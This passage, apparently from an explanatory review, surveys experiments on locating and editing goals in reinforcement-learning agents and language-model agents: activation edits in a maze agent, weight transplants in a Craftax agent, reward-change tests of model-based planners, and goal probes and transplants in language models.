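The edits worked best for squares near the path from the mouse's starting point to the top-right corner. The mouse was less likely to reach squares farther from that path, though the edits improved its odds at every distance. When the researchers copied in channel values from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway.

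Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", but most of their edits look more like changes of belief than of goal. The channels encode where the cheese is, so a mouse given a false value still wants cheese but looks for it in the wrong place. Giving a delivery robot a false address could have a similar result.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They measured the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted it while the mouse was moving. The mouse then usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. The same subtraction worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the subtraction had removed the desire for cheese, the position shouldn't have mattered. Adding the difference had no effect.

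The researchers came closer to changing the strength of a goal when they made the mouse more attracted to the top-right corner. They did this by adding the difference between a maze with a path to the extreme corner and one without. Even this edit might work by making the mouse "see" a path that isn't there. Subtracting the same difference also didn't make the corner less attractive.

Other agents may not have channels like these. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that must collect a blue, a green and a red key and then a gem. The same channels respond to all four items, at different levels, and none is reserved for a single item. In a maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and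 it could still find its way around.

Activity in that layer normally rises as the agent collects things, so the edit may again create a false belief, this time that the game is at a later stage and the blue key is gone. Subtracting 5.8 sent the agent to the red key only 52% of the time, and it was hard to predict which value would lead to which object. According to the summary, such edits may not work through the mechanism the network normally uses to choose.

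### Moving weights from retrained copies

Wentworth's retargeting proposal inspired a more direct attempt by a researcher in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, described in *Searching for Goals* (also posted as *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*). The agent is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and has about 5 million weights. It plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which it earns rewards for a long list of achievements. Many achievements depend on others, such as making a pickaxe, which requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The researcher hoped this would encourage the agent to plan and to switch between goals.

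The first approach used linear probes to look for the agent's current goal in its internal activity. The probes predicted the agent's next achievement, the next items it would gather and craft, and the next square it would interact with. They were very accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation. For example, an agent that has no wood and is standing next to a tree will probably gather wood next. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the agent represents a goal. Using their weights to steer the agent also didn't make it pursue other goals.

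The second approach was to look for the goal in the weights. The researcher trained 12 copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a different reward, such as for killing cows, making torches, mining coal or placing stone on water. The training penalised changes to the weights. The researcher then moved only the weights that had changed most in a copy into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough to make the original do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

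Five training runs with the same reward changed many of the same weights, so the selection was not arbitrary. The weights for hunting zombies also overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons. When the researcher moved two sets at once, the agent mostly pursued both goals.

This is good evidence that a small change to the weights can have a large effect on what the agent does, but weaker evidence that its goal was stored in a particular place. The penalty favored concentrated changes during training, which may partly explain why so few weights were enough. Moving the same number of randomly chosen weights from the retrained copy would show how much the choice of weights mattered. Each new goal also required its own training run, and someone who has already retrained a copy can use it instead of editing the original.

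The researcher calls the results inconclusive and thinks the agent has adjustable reflexes linked to particular goals. Training it to mine coal may just strengthen its existing tendency to mine coal when it sees some. The agent had no common set of goal weights that could be redirected to an arbitrary target. The researcher suggests that this might matter less for language models, which may have learned goals about almost anything from their training text.

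### Steering, habits and goals

Suppose someone edits the delivery robot and it starts driving into back yards to collect crates. The edit may only have steered the robot's behaviour, for instance by making it turn left more often. The edit may have strengthened a habit, if the robot already drove into some yards to turn round. Or it may have given the planner a new goal, so that the robot now works out how to reach crates in yards it has never visited.

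She can learn more by closing the gate to one of the yards. If she has only steered the robot, it will probably keep driving at the gate. If she has strengthened a habit, the robot will cope only if training taught it what to do about closed gates. If she has given a planner a new goal, it should look for another way in, even one the robot has never used. She could also choose a goal that training never rewarded but that the robot has the skills to achieve, since there would be no habit to strengthen.

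By this standard, Mini and colleagues steered the mouse. They used a goal it already had, which is more useful than pushing it in one direction because the mouse still found its way through the maze. To test for a new goal, they could try to make the mouse seek another object and then move that object. Their edits mark a fixed square, so the mouse would go to the object's old position.

The Craftax experiment most likely strengthened the agent's existing habits. Ten of the 12 new rewards were for things the original game also rewarded, at least the first time the agent did them. The other two, placing stone on water and on lava, were already useful for getting around. A better test would pick something the agent had no reason to do before, or remove the usual way of doing it after moving the weights. Neither experiment shows a planner pursuing a new goal.

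### Changing the reward of a model-based agent

Model-based agents should be easier to redirect. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) points out that a planner can use the same model of the environment for different rewards without adapting it. Researchers have tested whether agents do this, using a method based on neuroscience experiments that identify planning in people and rodents.

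The test uses two destinations, A and B. At first, reaching A earns a reward of 4 and reaching B earns 2, so the agent learns to go to A from almost everywhere. The researchers then cut the reward at A to 1 and confine the agent to a small area around A while it practises. An agent that plans should work out that B is now the better choice from nearly everywhere else without first practising there, whereas an agent that relies on habit will keep going to A.

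*The LoCA Regret* (2020) reports that MuZero did better on this test than a model-free agent but fell well short of ideal planning. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found that DreamerV2 and the related agent PlaNet failed the test. When DreamerV2 kept its old records, its model continued to overestimate the reward at A. When the researchers deleted the records, the model learned the new reward at A but forgot the rewards elsewhere.

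Part of this problem can be fixed. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports that both agents came close to the best possible score when they discarded only the outdated records from the area that had changed.

Wan and colleagues also compared three very simple model-based agents. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one passed the test. It kept recalculating the values of randomly chosen states, so the new information about A reached the values of states throughout the environment. Another recalculated only the value of the state it was in, which left the old values everywhere else. Wan and colleagues believe a similar problem partly explains MuZero's result. As with the robot sent to collect crates, the old goal can remain in the value function.

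These agents had to learn the new reward from experience. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, built one in which a person can simply write it in. They modified DreamerV3 so that it predicts a few named properties of each state, such as the agent's coordinates, and calculates the reward from those alone. If the goal is the square $(x_g, y_g)$, the predicted chance of a reward is

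$$P(x = x_g)\cdot P(y = y_g).$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to $x = 3$ and 0.8 to $y = 5$. The predicted chance of a reward at (3, 5) is then 0.72. To send the agent somewhere else, its owner replaces those two coordinates and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

Researchers trained models on navigation tasks and on Sokoban, then changed the goal to the opposite side of the map. A tree search used each model to pursue the new goal without further training. The search succeeded in 102 of 135 episodes (75.6%) with models that had learned from the true properties of every state, and in 69.6% with models that had seen those properties only for certain states, such as possible goals. The same search succeeded in 79.3% of episodes with a perfect simulator, so most of the failures were probably due to the search. In the hardest Sokoban task, the search with a model trained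 on every state's properties moved every box to its new target in six of nine episodes, but took an average of 72.5 more moves than necessary.

This is the clearest case of someone giving a planner a new goal. It worked because the designers had provided a way to set one, and because the search had no policy prior or value function left over from the old goal. The lack of that guidance is probably why the search struggled with distant targets. The new goal also has to be expressed in terms of the named properties. In Sokoban these were only the positions of the boxes, so the owner couldn't tell the agent where the player should end up.

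Tamassia and colleagues also tried training a new policy and value function inside the model. With full information about the named properties, their agents adapted almost immediately on all five tasks. Ordinary DreamerV3 nearly always failed, even after the researchers relabelled its old records with the new rewards. But DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original task in two of the five environments, so its failures there are weak evidence about changing goals.

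### Goals in language-model agents

Little research has tried to edit the lasting goals of language-model agents. Most existing work concerns goals given in the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square on a grid drawn in text. Probes could read where the model took the goal to be, usually within two squares. The researchers also replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. This changed its choice of action only when they did it in every layer at once. As with the mouse, such an edit would change where the agent thinks the goal is, not what it wants.

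The model also preferred to pick up keys, though nobody had asked it to. When the researchers put a useless key on one of two equally short paths, the model picked it up 67% of the time. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how goals from earlier training carry over in much simpler agents, which learn to pursue one object and then another.

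Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used the same model on a grid with a key and a locked door. When they inserted part of the reasoning text from one decision into another and forced the model to choose a move, it followed the inserted reasoning. Editing the model's activations during the reasoning gave them only limited control, even though probes could read a good deal from those activations. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. An overseer would have more success editing this agent's written reasoning than its activations, though either edit would change only the next move.

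The most successful transplant so far involves smaller goals. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model with 32 billion weights a list of two to four operations to program, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose output encodes the next operation. Before the model started writing an operation, they could turn this output into a correct description of it more than 90% of the time. When they inserted the output into the model as it wrote a program in another language, the model usually wrote the same operation in that language. Another language model judged these results and gave credit for partial matches, so the figures may be somewhat high.

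This does more than steer the next word, because the model found a new way to do the same thing. But the goal doesn't seem to be stored in one place where an editor could overwrite it. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading its instructions, compares them with what it has written so far and works out what remains. They could redirect it halfway through an operation by changing what the heads read from the instructions. However, cutting the 122 heads off from the instructions did little harm, and the model's success fell sharply only when they cut off 250. Models of this size also don't reliably continue an operation when someone puts an obstacle in the way, so they would probably fail a test like the closed gate.
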